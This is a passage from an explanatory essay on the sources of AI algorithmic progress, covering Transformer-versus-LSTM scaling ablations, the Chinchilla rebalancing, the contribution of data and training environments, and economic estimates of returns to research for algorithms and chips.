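Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total gain from the contributions of individual improvements. They began with ablation experiments, in which they varied one component at a time in a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

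| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

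Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Position encoding marks the order of the tokens. The activation function is a small calculation inside each block. A learning-rate schedule sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training.

The gains from separate changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by undoing four later changes together. If the separately measured gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33× as efficient. For the step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the gains gives 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×.

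Their explanation is that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so putting a single old part back does more harm than it did alongside the other parts of its time. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of curves fitted through many runs changes 1.33× to 2.7× and 7.9× to 5.9×, but both new figures are still well short of the products.

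Multiplying together the improvements that AI companies list could greatly overstate the total gain, even if each figure is correct when measured alone. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds changes that save compute. Amodei put the common ones at about 1.2×, some at 2× and a rare few at 10×.

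Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for estimates in other papers. They found about 2× for mixture of experts, up to 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, and the 22,000× is about 290 times larger than that.

### A gain that grows with compute

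Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the gains were bigger in bigger models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, the smallest with about 1.6 million parameters and the largest with 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached for the compute used:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 · *C*^−0.067

Retro Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 · *C*^−0.089

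*C* is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid on this text. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases because its exponent is larger (0.089, against 0.067 for the LSTM). Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs about 0.000077 · *C*^0.33 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, where 0.33 is 0.089/0.067 − 1.

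| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 times |
| 10²⁰ | 280 times |
| 10²² | 1,300 times |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5, even though the two designs stay the same. Only the first row is near the range of the experiments, and the other rows are extrapolated.

The post-2017 changes, by contrast, barely changed the exponent. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the retro version, close enough that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. That is a simplification, since even this small difference would nearly double the gain between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP if it persisted. Switching optimizers also had little effect on the exponent.

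The other growing gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify comes from correcting the rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use for the old rule give a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the new rule gives one of about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. Following the new rule, a developer can match the old model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

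The old rule wasted little compute in the small models that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, but the waste grew as developers scaled up. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted until 2022 because it mattered little before then and finding it took a series of very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7× figure without training any models for it, assuming that developers had been following the old rule. Ho and colleagues give some support for that assumption. GPT-3 and PaLM, two of the largest models of the time, had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, roughly what the rule recommended.

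### Most of the gain comes from two changes

With these two changes included, Gundlach and colleagues reach a total gain of 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they give for a typical notable model of 2023. The individual gains multiply to give the total, so each one's share has to be calculated from logarithms, which add.

| Source | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
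| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total. Most of the third row is the 2× gain from mixture of experts, a figure taken from other papers. The many small refinements made to the Transformer up to 2023 must have taken researchers a great deal of time, but they account for very little of the total.

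Ho and colleagues had attributed a much smaller gain to the Transformer, about 7.2×, or a fifth of the total. The difference probably comes from their formula, which let the Transformer lower the loss by a fixed proportion but not change the slope. The Transformer's growing advantage over older designs would then have been counted as an effect of the date.

Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1× a year. Raising 4.1 to the power 0.33 gives about 1.6, so a developer who took the 2017 Transformer and only made it bigger would appear to gain about 60 per cent a year on the LSTM. This explains the 63 per cent growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for a developer who never changes the design. The gain over another Transformer stays flat because the two Transformers' curves are nearly parallel.

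This part of the measured progress would stop if compute budgets stopped growing, no matter how many researchers the laboratories employed.

One reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that the effect could account for the whole trend, because Ho and colleagues had many models of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, that should have shown up in the statistics. The reader conceded, however, that compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

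Developers with little compute gained much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, gives 32× over the same period. The common claim that algorithms improve faster than chips may be true only for large training runs.

### How reliable the 3,360× is

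The experiments behind the 3,360× figure were small, with the final runs taking three days on eight older-model graphics chips. According to Epoch AI, the LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so the total depends on extending a line about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, which greatly magnifies small errors in the slope. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×. The finding that two changes account for most of the total was more robust and held in every variation they tried.

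The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Leaving out dropout, a standard technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other overlooked settings might narrow the gap further. Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture changes the slope in general. Several found almost no effect, while one on speech found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

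A factor of 6.5 remains between 3,360× and 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from data selection, tokenizers, many smaller inventions or an error in the exponents. Including their upper estimates for data and tokenizers would reduce the gap to about 1.3×. But the gap needs little explanation, because each of the two numbers is uncertain by far more than a factor of 6.5.

Any total in FLOP also leaves out the benefit of methods that make training more stable, or make the same arithmetic run faster, without reducing the number of operations. A reader of Byrnes's essay collected figures on the share of their chips' theoretical speed that large training runs achieve, and found about 30 per cent in 2019 and between 38 and 55 per cent in later years. Byrnes infers that engineers have to work hard just to keep this share from falling as companies link more chips together. Larger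 runs need this work, but it hardly appears in any measure of algorithmic progress.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10×, or about 30 per cent a year. Another reader objected, listing more than a dozen later techniques that the ablations had missed, including the Muon optimizer, which the reader credited with a gain of about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques were important but came after mid-2023, the end of the period studied.

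As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small public project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning methods, 2.5× to faster code and 8× to better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but better data is the largest.

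### Better data

Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly by combining each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. The text for 2019 was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The text for 2025 was UltraFineWeb, a scrape of the whole web filtered to the pages that a trained classifier rated as useful. They scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

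When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, the improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. As with the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain, since the 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP would give about 44×. This is consistent with their finding that the effects of recipe and data on test scores mostly add up, because test scores are measured in points and these gains are measured as factors of compute.

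The shortfall makes it harder to say how much of the progress is due to data. Suppose both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination. If the data changes first, it contributes 12× and the new recipe adds about 1.25×. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 3.7× and the new data adds about 4×. Data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more in the second.

Patel and Han think work on models contributed mainly by making large training runs possible, because it prevented the failures that occur as networks and clusters of chips grow. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't show that benefit, so they warn against concluding that this work mattered little. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. A developer who filters heavily may also run short of text and have to repeat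 it many times, which usually works less well than using a larger, slightly worse collection.

Evidence from larger runs is limited. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study of web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, which claimed a 10× gain for its own new dataset and found that most older ones were within 3× of each other. If that is right, good data still helps at a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget, although leading models use far more compute than that.

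Which data is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, gave much worse results in the experiment than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han don't find this surprising, because most of what the Pile adds is little help with general multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

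### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

A year before this experiment, Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters were crediting algorithms with gains that came from data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. He describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what the tests measure.

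Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposed an experiment to settle the matter that closely resembles the one Patel and Han ran. He does count reinforcement learning as a major algorithmic advance, and he thinks that true changes of method began to matter more around 2025. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for the importance of data. That argument could explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which gains that depend on scale cannot easily explain.

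When readers discussed *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* online, one pointed out that better data might not have affected the 22,000× figure much, because it measures loss on a fixed text, and training on excellent mathematics problems does little to help a model predict Wikipedia. A co-author of the Gundlach paper added that its results didn't show that better data accounted for all the progress. Ho and colleagues had said that they couldn't separate data quality from better use of data, so some of their residual may still come from data. Data most plausibly contributed a modest part of the fall in loss and a much larger part of the rise in test scores. Since people care more about what models can do than about their loss, Millidge may be right about the progress that matters most even if he is wrong about the 22,000× figure.

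Another objection is that some data cannot be produced or used without the right method. One of Byrnes's readers gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its algorithm produced its training data, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused its success. The same applies to any exercise that is useless until someone invents a way of training on it. Economists call such data and methods complements, and no calculation of shares can fully separate their contributions.

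Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model's efficiency comes from better methods or better data, as with Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's AI company DeepMind. A reader of Byrnes found that Gopher matched the score of two public model families of 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as a sign of superior methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. If the books were responsible, the scarce input was access to a large collection of books.

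### Expert-written data and training environments

Developers could cheaply collect training material that already existed on the web. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on material that someone has to make. Much of it is for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a person or a program judges the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The task, the software the model works in and the means of judging success are together called an environment.

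In the industry newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that make these environments. (This is Dylan Patel, not the Patel of the data experiment.) Some of the companies hire programmers to copy well-known websites so that a model can practise ordering a meal or booking a ride. A copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, for a total of several million dollars. That is little for such a company, and it can reuse the copies to train later models.

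Programming tasks, for example, are built from years of other people's code and tests, and building them takes engineers and computing power. One public project, SWE-rebench, began with about 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to open-source software. It kept only those with suitable tests, had an AI model write the installation instructions, and ran the tests for each change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and every failing test passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 similar coding tasks to train its V3.2 model.

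When no program can judge an answer, companies pay experts such as doctors, lawyers and financiers to design tasks, write example solutions and draw up marking schemes. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, a large supplier of such work, at close to $1 billion, and that of its rival Scale AI at more than $1.4 billion in 2024. These experts help improve models, but most do no AI research, so a count of AI researchers would exclude most of them.

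It is much harder to say how much all this has added. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came entirely from later stages of training, which would be strong evidence that those stages matter. However, this is a newsletter's account, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI also used more compute for reinforcement learning and improved its methods during those months, so the environments can't explain all of the progress.

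The first reasoning models learned by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI lists an estimate that their gain on difficult science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using roughly 10× as much training compute. This estimate also combines the effects of method, data and reinforcement compute, and such models cost more to run. Ho found too little public information about companies' use of compute after pretraining to work out a trend.

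Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways data can fall short: there may be too little of a familiar kind, its quality may be too low, or it may not cover a skill at all. Environments and expert demonstrations mostly help with quality and coverage. The value of adding coverage depends on how far skills carry over from one task to another. Developers can manage with a limited set of environments if training on tax returns helps a model with other kinds of accounting, but otherwise they need new ones for each kind of work. Forethought thinks this carry-over still seems fairly limited.

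Data quality may also become harder to improve. Until now, developers have mostly filtered out bad text or recorded what skilled people already know how to do. To go beyond the best human experts, they would have to create better examples from scratch, for instance by letting a model think for a long time about each one. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, since it's often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. In many fields the data is already close to expert level. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, as Forethought thinks plausible, the added difficulty may be small.

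## Researchers: their number, their judgement and their falling returns

Building datasets and training environments takes a lot of human work, but most of it is not research. Researchers decide what to try next and work out whether it helped. When people say that an AI laboratory depends on talent, they may mean that it needs many researchers, researchers who run experiments well, or researchers who can tell in advance which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this last ability research taste, and a company can have very little of it even if it employs many competent programmers.

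Economists have mostly studied the number of researchers and the spending on research, because it is easier to find data on these than on skill or judgement. They generally find that a technology needs more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. This holds for chips, although chips seem to have gained about five times as much as algorithms from the same percentage growth in research effort.

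### Headcount and salaries

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and another that OpenAI and Anthropic grew about as fast from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, a company grows 18-fold in roughly three or four years, while research effort on chips took more than four decades to grow that much.

The staff figures cover all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and support staff. AI companies became large commercial businesses during those years, so their research teams may have grown more slowly than their total staff. Cunningham and colleagues would like the companies to publish figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior.

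Salaries also indicate how much researchers matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on salaries adds as much to research effort as the last dollar it spends on anything else. In that case, increasing an input by 1 per cent raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. With a share of one third, hiring 10 per cent more researchers adds about 3 per cent to research effort.

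This is only a rough guide, since a company that overrates its researchers will spend too much on them. The third is also a share of training costs, and the share for research as a whole may differ.

### Running an experiment well and choosing the right one

Execution covers writing the code, finding the bugs and running the experiment properly. Bad execution can make a good idea look useless. For example, when Gundlach and colleagues stopped using dropout in one small LSTM, its loss fell sharply, so anyone judging the design by the earlier result would have underrated it.

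Cunningham and colleagues also give a rough labour cost for one narrow problem, training the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible. Contributors to a public effort to do this suggested in interviews that each 1 per cent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The figure covers thinking of a change as well as coding and testing it, so it doesn't separate execution from taste.

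*rTaste* (2026) describes taste as the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. A researcher without it can run every experiment correctly and still waste the budget on tests whose results were predictable. If one idea in twenty works, a researcher who can recognise half of the bad ones in advance needs about half as many experiments for each success.

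Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability in *TasteVal*. They set eight open-ended AI research problems and recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem. The experts decided what to run and interpreted the results, but the same AI coding system wrote everyone's code, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the scores. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end GPU. If one researcher reaches a given score in 20 hours and another needs 40, they credit the faster one with twice the taste.

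Jaffe and Sherburn tried AI models in the researcher's role and compared them with the best human attempt at each problem. The strongest model did 2.3 times as well, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The coding system was the same in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from better choices about what to run and what to conclude. Even among capable researchers, then, taste can change the computing a result requires by a factor of about two.

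By this definition, taste multiplies the value of experimental compute, so doubling a researcher's taste helps as much as doubling the speed of their GPU. Headcounts don't measure taste, because they count researchers with excellent and terrible taste equally.

*TasteVal* covers only the experimental side of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problems in advance and chose ones that gave quick, clear feedback. Choosing the problem may well matter more, since good experiments on a pointless question achieve little. *rTaste* cites a 2026 assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

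### The law of idea production

To compare different technologies, economists usually combine staff, equipment and everything else that research uses into a single quantity, research effort. Charles Jones's rule, which earlier had labour as its only input, then becomes

*dA/dt* = *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* is again the level of the technology, such as transistor density for chips or, for algorithms, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given performance. *dA/dt* is the yearly improvement in *A*, and *R* is that year's research effort.

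The exponent λ is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent.

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, constant effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, constant effort produces the same absolute gain every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as the technology improves.

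Dividing both sides by *A* gives the technology's growth rate, *g_A*:

*g_A* = *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

More effort raises the growth rate, while past progress lowers it. To see how the two forces balance, take the logarithm of both sides and look at how fast each side changes over time. With *g_R* as the growth rate of research effort, this gives

growth rate of *g_A* = λ · *g_R* − β · *g_A*

If the technology grows at a steady rate, *g_A* doesn't change and the left side is zero. It follows that λ · *g_R* = β · *g_A*, and so

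*g_A* / *g_R* = λ / β

This ratio is the return to research, the percentage by which a technology improves for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. Economists can estimate it from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. The equation also shows why growth tends to settle at a steady rate. If the technology improves faster than that, β · *g_A* exceeds λ · *g_R* and the improvement slows.

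These growth rates are continuous, calculated with natural logarithms. Something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10, and something that doubles every two years grows at about 0.35.

The return to research also determines how much more work each doubling of the technology takes. Leaving aside the penalty for working in parallel, a return of 1 means each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. With a return of 5, it takes about 15 per cent more, and with a return of 0.5, it takes four times as much.

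### Eighteen times the effort to keep Moore's law going

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. An 18-fold increase in research effort over those 43 years is growth of about 6.8 per cent a year. The return to research, which is the ratio of these two growth rates, is therefore about 5.

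Bloom and colleagues instead emphasise research productivity, which they define as the technology's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers. Growth stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so by this measure the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. That fall is consistent with a return of 5, which implies that each doubling takes about 15 per cent more research than the last. After 21 doublings, the next one therefore takes about 18 times as much research as the first.

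Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" here by dividing research spending by an estimate of researchers' wages, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*. If a company spends $10 million on research and the going wage is $200,000, this method gives 50 researchers, even if half of the money went on equipment and the company employs only 25. The 18-fold increase therefore already includes spending on equipment and materials from chip companies' research budgets. It also includes some of the value of talent, because a scientist who earns ten times the usual wage counts as ten researchers.

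The method mostly leaves out production machinery, which companies treat as capital spending, and what engineers learn from volume production. These omissions matter a great deal for chips. If the missing inputs grew faster than research spending, total effort grew by more than 6.8 per cent a year and the true return was below 5.

Matching research effort to the technology it improved can be harder than measuring either. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of artificial light because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they saw no way to add up the relevant research. They reported only the cases in which they felt most confident. These included chips, crop yields and medicine, and research productivity fell in all three. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that applied the same method outside the United States and also found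 research becoming more expensive.

### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on how one defines an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, the productivity of chip researchers fell by a factor of 18. But if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose by a factor of 64,197, because the number on a chip was growing by far more each year in 2014 than in 1971. The transistor counts alone can't show which definition is right.

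Guzey and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues define ideas inconsistently. For chips, Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, but for medicine they count the years that research adds to life expectancy, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Crop yields also rose in a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues kept the percentage definition for them. Guzey and colleagues think that choosing a definition to fit the trend almost guarantees the conclusion, because if the historical trend always counts as a constant flow of ideas, any increase in the number of researchers must appear as a fall in productivity.

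Guzey and colleagues' essay includes a reply from Bloom and colleagues as an appendix. Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of the point in their original paper, where they called their definition of an idea convenient and suggested that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

The objection matters less for the return to research than it first appears, because the law of idea production is consistent with both of Guzey's numbers. If λ is 1 and the return is 5, β is about 0.2. The number of transistors that a given amount of research adds then grows roughly as *A*^0.8, while the percentage it adds shrinks roughly as *A*^(−0.2). By 2014, that meant an enormous increase in the number and about an 18-fold fall in the percentage. Whether ideas became harder to find therefore depends largely on whether an "idea" means a fixed number of added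 transistors or a fixed percentage increase.

The other main objection from Guzey and colleagues, which is more serious for anyone drawing general conclusions, is that progress in any single field may slow while people open up new fields that more than make up for it. Someone who had studied only vacuum tubes would have learned little about the future of computing. Bloom and colleagues recognised the problem and turned to figures for the whole economy, but Guzey and colleagues regard those figures as a terrible measure of innovation. Likewise, the return to research on algorithms measured on one kind of model may not hold for whatever replaces it.

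### The return to research on algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research on algorithms at about 1, because they take algorithmic progress and research effort to grow at the same rate of about ln 3, which means tripling each year. The figure for progress comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year. For research effort, Cunningham and colleagues use annual growth of up to threefold in staff and about 3.3-fold in computing chips. Combining the two would normally require weighting them by their shares of spending, which nobody outside the companies knows, but the weights make no difference if both triple every year. They left out the compute that AI assistants use, because it was probably small until recently.

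The estimated return depends heavily on the figure used for progress, and Cunningham and colleagues list several. If research effort triples every year, Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 1.5× a year for small models gives a return of 0.4, and their 2.5× for the largest models gives 0.8. Ho's more recent estimate of 10× a year, which covers all stages of training, gives 2.1. If research effort only doubled each year, the same three figures would give returns of 0.6, 1.3 and 3.3. A return of 1 is therefore a reasonable guess within a wide range, though even the highest of these values is well below the figure for chips.

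Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who all worked at Epoch AI, call the simple ratio of growth rates "naive" and suitable only for rough estimates. They prefer statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved fairly steadily for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software.

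| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. Forethought adds that even this range is too narrow, because the number of researchers in a field may be a poor measure of the effort put into it. For computer chess, one could reasonably count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster than the broad one because it starts from almost nothing, so using it gives a lower estimate of the return.

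A useful measure of research effort should at least let a statistician reject the hypothesis that effort makes no difference (λ = 0 in the formula). Erdil and colleagues report that in practice it often doesn't. This is hardly evidence that research is useless, because technology and effort both tend to rise smoothly, so a model that assumes steady progress over time fits the data about as well. But estimates of the return therefore depend heavily on the assumption that effort caused the progress.

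Eth and Davidson estimate a higher return than Cunningham and colleagues do. They start from numbers like those in the table and allow up to a doubling for faster running of models and improvements made after the main training, because these multiply the gains from better training. They allow perhaps another doubling for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess is a return of between 1 and 4. They halve this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of computing hardware stops growing, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and would no longer reach new scales of training where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements.

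The two doublings are guesses, which Eth and Davidson acknowledge by giving wide ranges. The reduction for fixed hardware is at least as important, because it accounts for the part of the apparent return to researchers that came from their computers.

### What the gap between chips and algorithms means

Algorithms have improved much faster than chips in recent years, even though the estimated return to research is 5 for chips and 1 for algorithms. Under the law, this is possible because AI companies increased their research effort much faster than the chip industry ever did. If the estimates are right, each doubling of a chip's density took about 15 per cent more research than the last, while each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took 100 per cent more.

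The return compares percentages and depends on how progress is measured, so it doesn't show that chip engineers are five times as productive as AI researchers. A chip twice as dense has lines only about 1.4 times as narrow, so measuring progress by line width would halve the growth rate and give a return of about 2.5. Davidson instead measured the cost of computing power and found returns of about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for GPUs from 2006 to 2022, though he and Eth think these may be somewhat too high.

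The chip figures also span four decades in a large industry, while the figures for AI staff span two or three years at a handful of young companies. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson use a median improvement rate of about 28 per cent a year over several decades on problems with large datasets. From 1970 to 2014, programming jobs in the United States increased about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, which they treat as growth of roughly 7 per cent a year. These rates give a return of about 4, close to the figure for chips over almost the same years. Eth and Davidson advise particular scepticism about this number because most programmers don't invent algorithms. Still, it suggests that much of the gap may come from comparing an established industry with a very young one.

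Another possible explanation, the way economists adjust for prices, accounts for very little of the gap. Bloom and colleagues divide all research spending by wages, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count the quantity of compute, which gets cheaper every year. A company might split its research budget equally between staff and compute, then triple the amount of both in a year while the price of compute falls by a quarter and wages stay the same. Its spending would rise about 2.6-fold, so Bloom's method would record slower growth in effort and a return of about 1.14 instead of 1.

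Correcting for larger training runs would widen the gap. If the threefold annual improvement includes the roughly 60 per cent a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scaling up an unchanged Transformer, better methods account for only about 1.9× a year, and the return to research falls to roughly 0.6. This adjustment is crude because the two estimates use different methods, but it shows that a return of 1 may overstate researchers' contribution.

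It seems fairly certain that progress in algorithms has relied on very rapid growth in research effort. If that effort stayed at its current level, the law, taken literally, implies that the technology's growth rate would halve after 1/(λ · *g_R*) years. With λ at 1, that is about 15 years for chips and 11 months for algorithms. A smaller λ would lengthen both times by the same factor. Research effort includes compute as well as people, so a freeze on hiring alone would have a smaller effect.

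### The penalty for adding people in parallel

Doubling a research team rarely doubles its output. Some researchers unknowingly try the same idea, and everyone spends more time keeping up with each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and it is why they usually expect λ to be below 1.

Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates of λ, the exponent on research effort, several of which use patents to count ideas. Most fall between 0.1 and 0.5, although one study's range reaches 0.85. If λ is 0.3, doubling the effort raises the pace of progress by 23 per cent, and a laboratory would need about ten times the effort to double the pace. Tripling the effort, as the AI companies may have done each year, would raise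 it by 39 per cent.

These estimates mostly describe whole countries or broad groups of industries, so they may not apply to a single AI company. Estimates of the formula's exponent 1−β, which describes how past ideas affect new ones, range from 0.02 to 1.44. A value above 1 would mean that progress makes further percentage gains easier, the opposite of what Bloom and colleagues found.

The return to research doesn't determine how quickly extra researchers help. Two fields can both have a return of 1 even if λ and β are both 1 in the first and both 0.3 in the second. If research effort doubles permanently, each technology eventually becomes twice as good as it would otherwise have been. The pace of progress doubles immediately in the first field but rises by only 23 per cent at first in the second, where the full benefit takes much longer to arrive. λ therefore matters more to a company that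 hopes to overtake a rival this year, while the ratio of λ to β matters more to a government planning for the next 20 years.

Part of the penalty comes from the need to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning, whereas a larger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round. Similarly, one researcher who tests an idea a week for four weeks can use each result to choose the next idea, but four researchers who each test one idea in the same week can't. Working in a group also doesn't seem to improve taste in experiments, at least among AI agents. In *rTaste*, a team of agents on average proposed experiments that were not measurably better than those of a single agent using the same model.

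Some of the apparent parallel penalty may come from a change in who gets hired. A company that triples its staff in a year probably can't keep its hiring standards as high, and newcomers need time to learn how its systems work. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's argument that the latest researcher to join a field may be less productive than the average one, and that dividing spending by wages may not fully correct for this. If so, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and the return to each unit of effort is higher than the simple ratio implies.

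## Experiments and the computing power they use

Researchers find most improvements in machine learning by making a change and measuring what happens, because theory rarely predicts which change will help. Good judgment about what to try lets them run fewer experiments, but they still need to run some, and these take computing power. AI companies spend several times as much on computing for research and development as on the final training runs of the models they release, though people disagree about how much of this spending the improvements required.

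### Why researchers rely on trial

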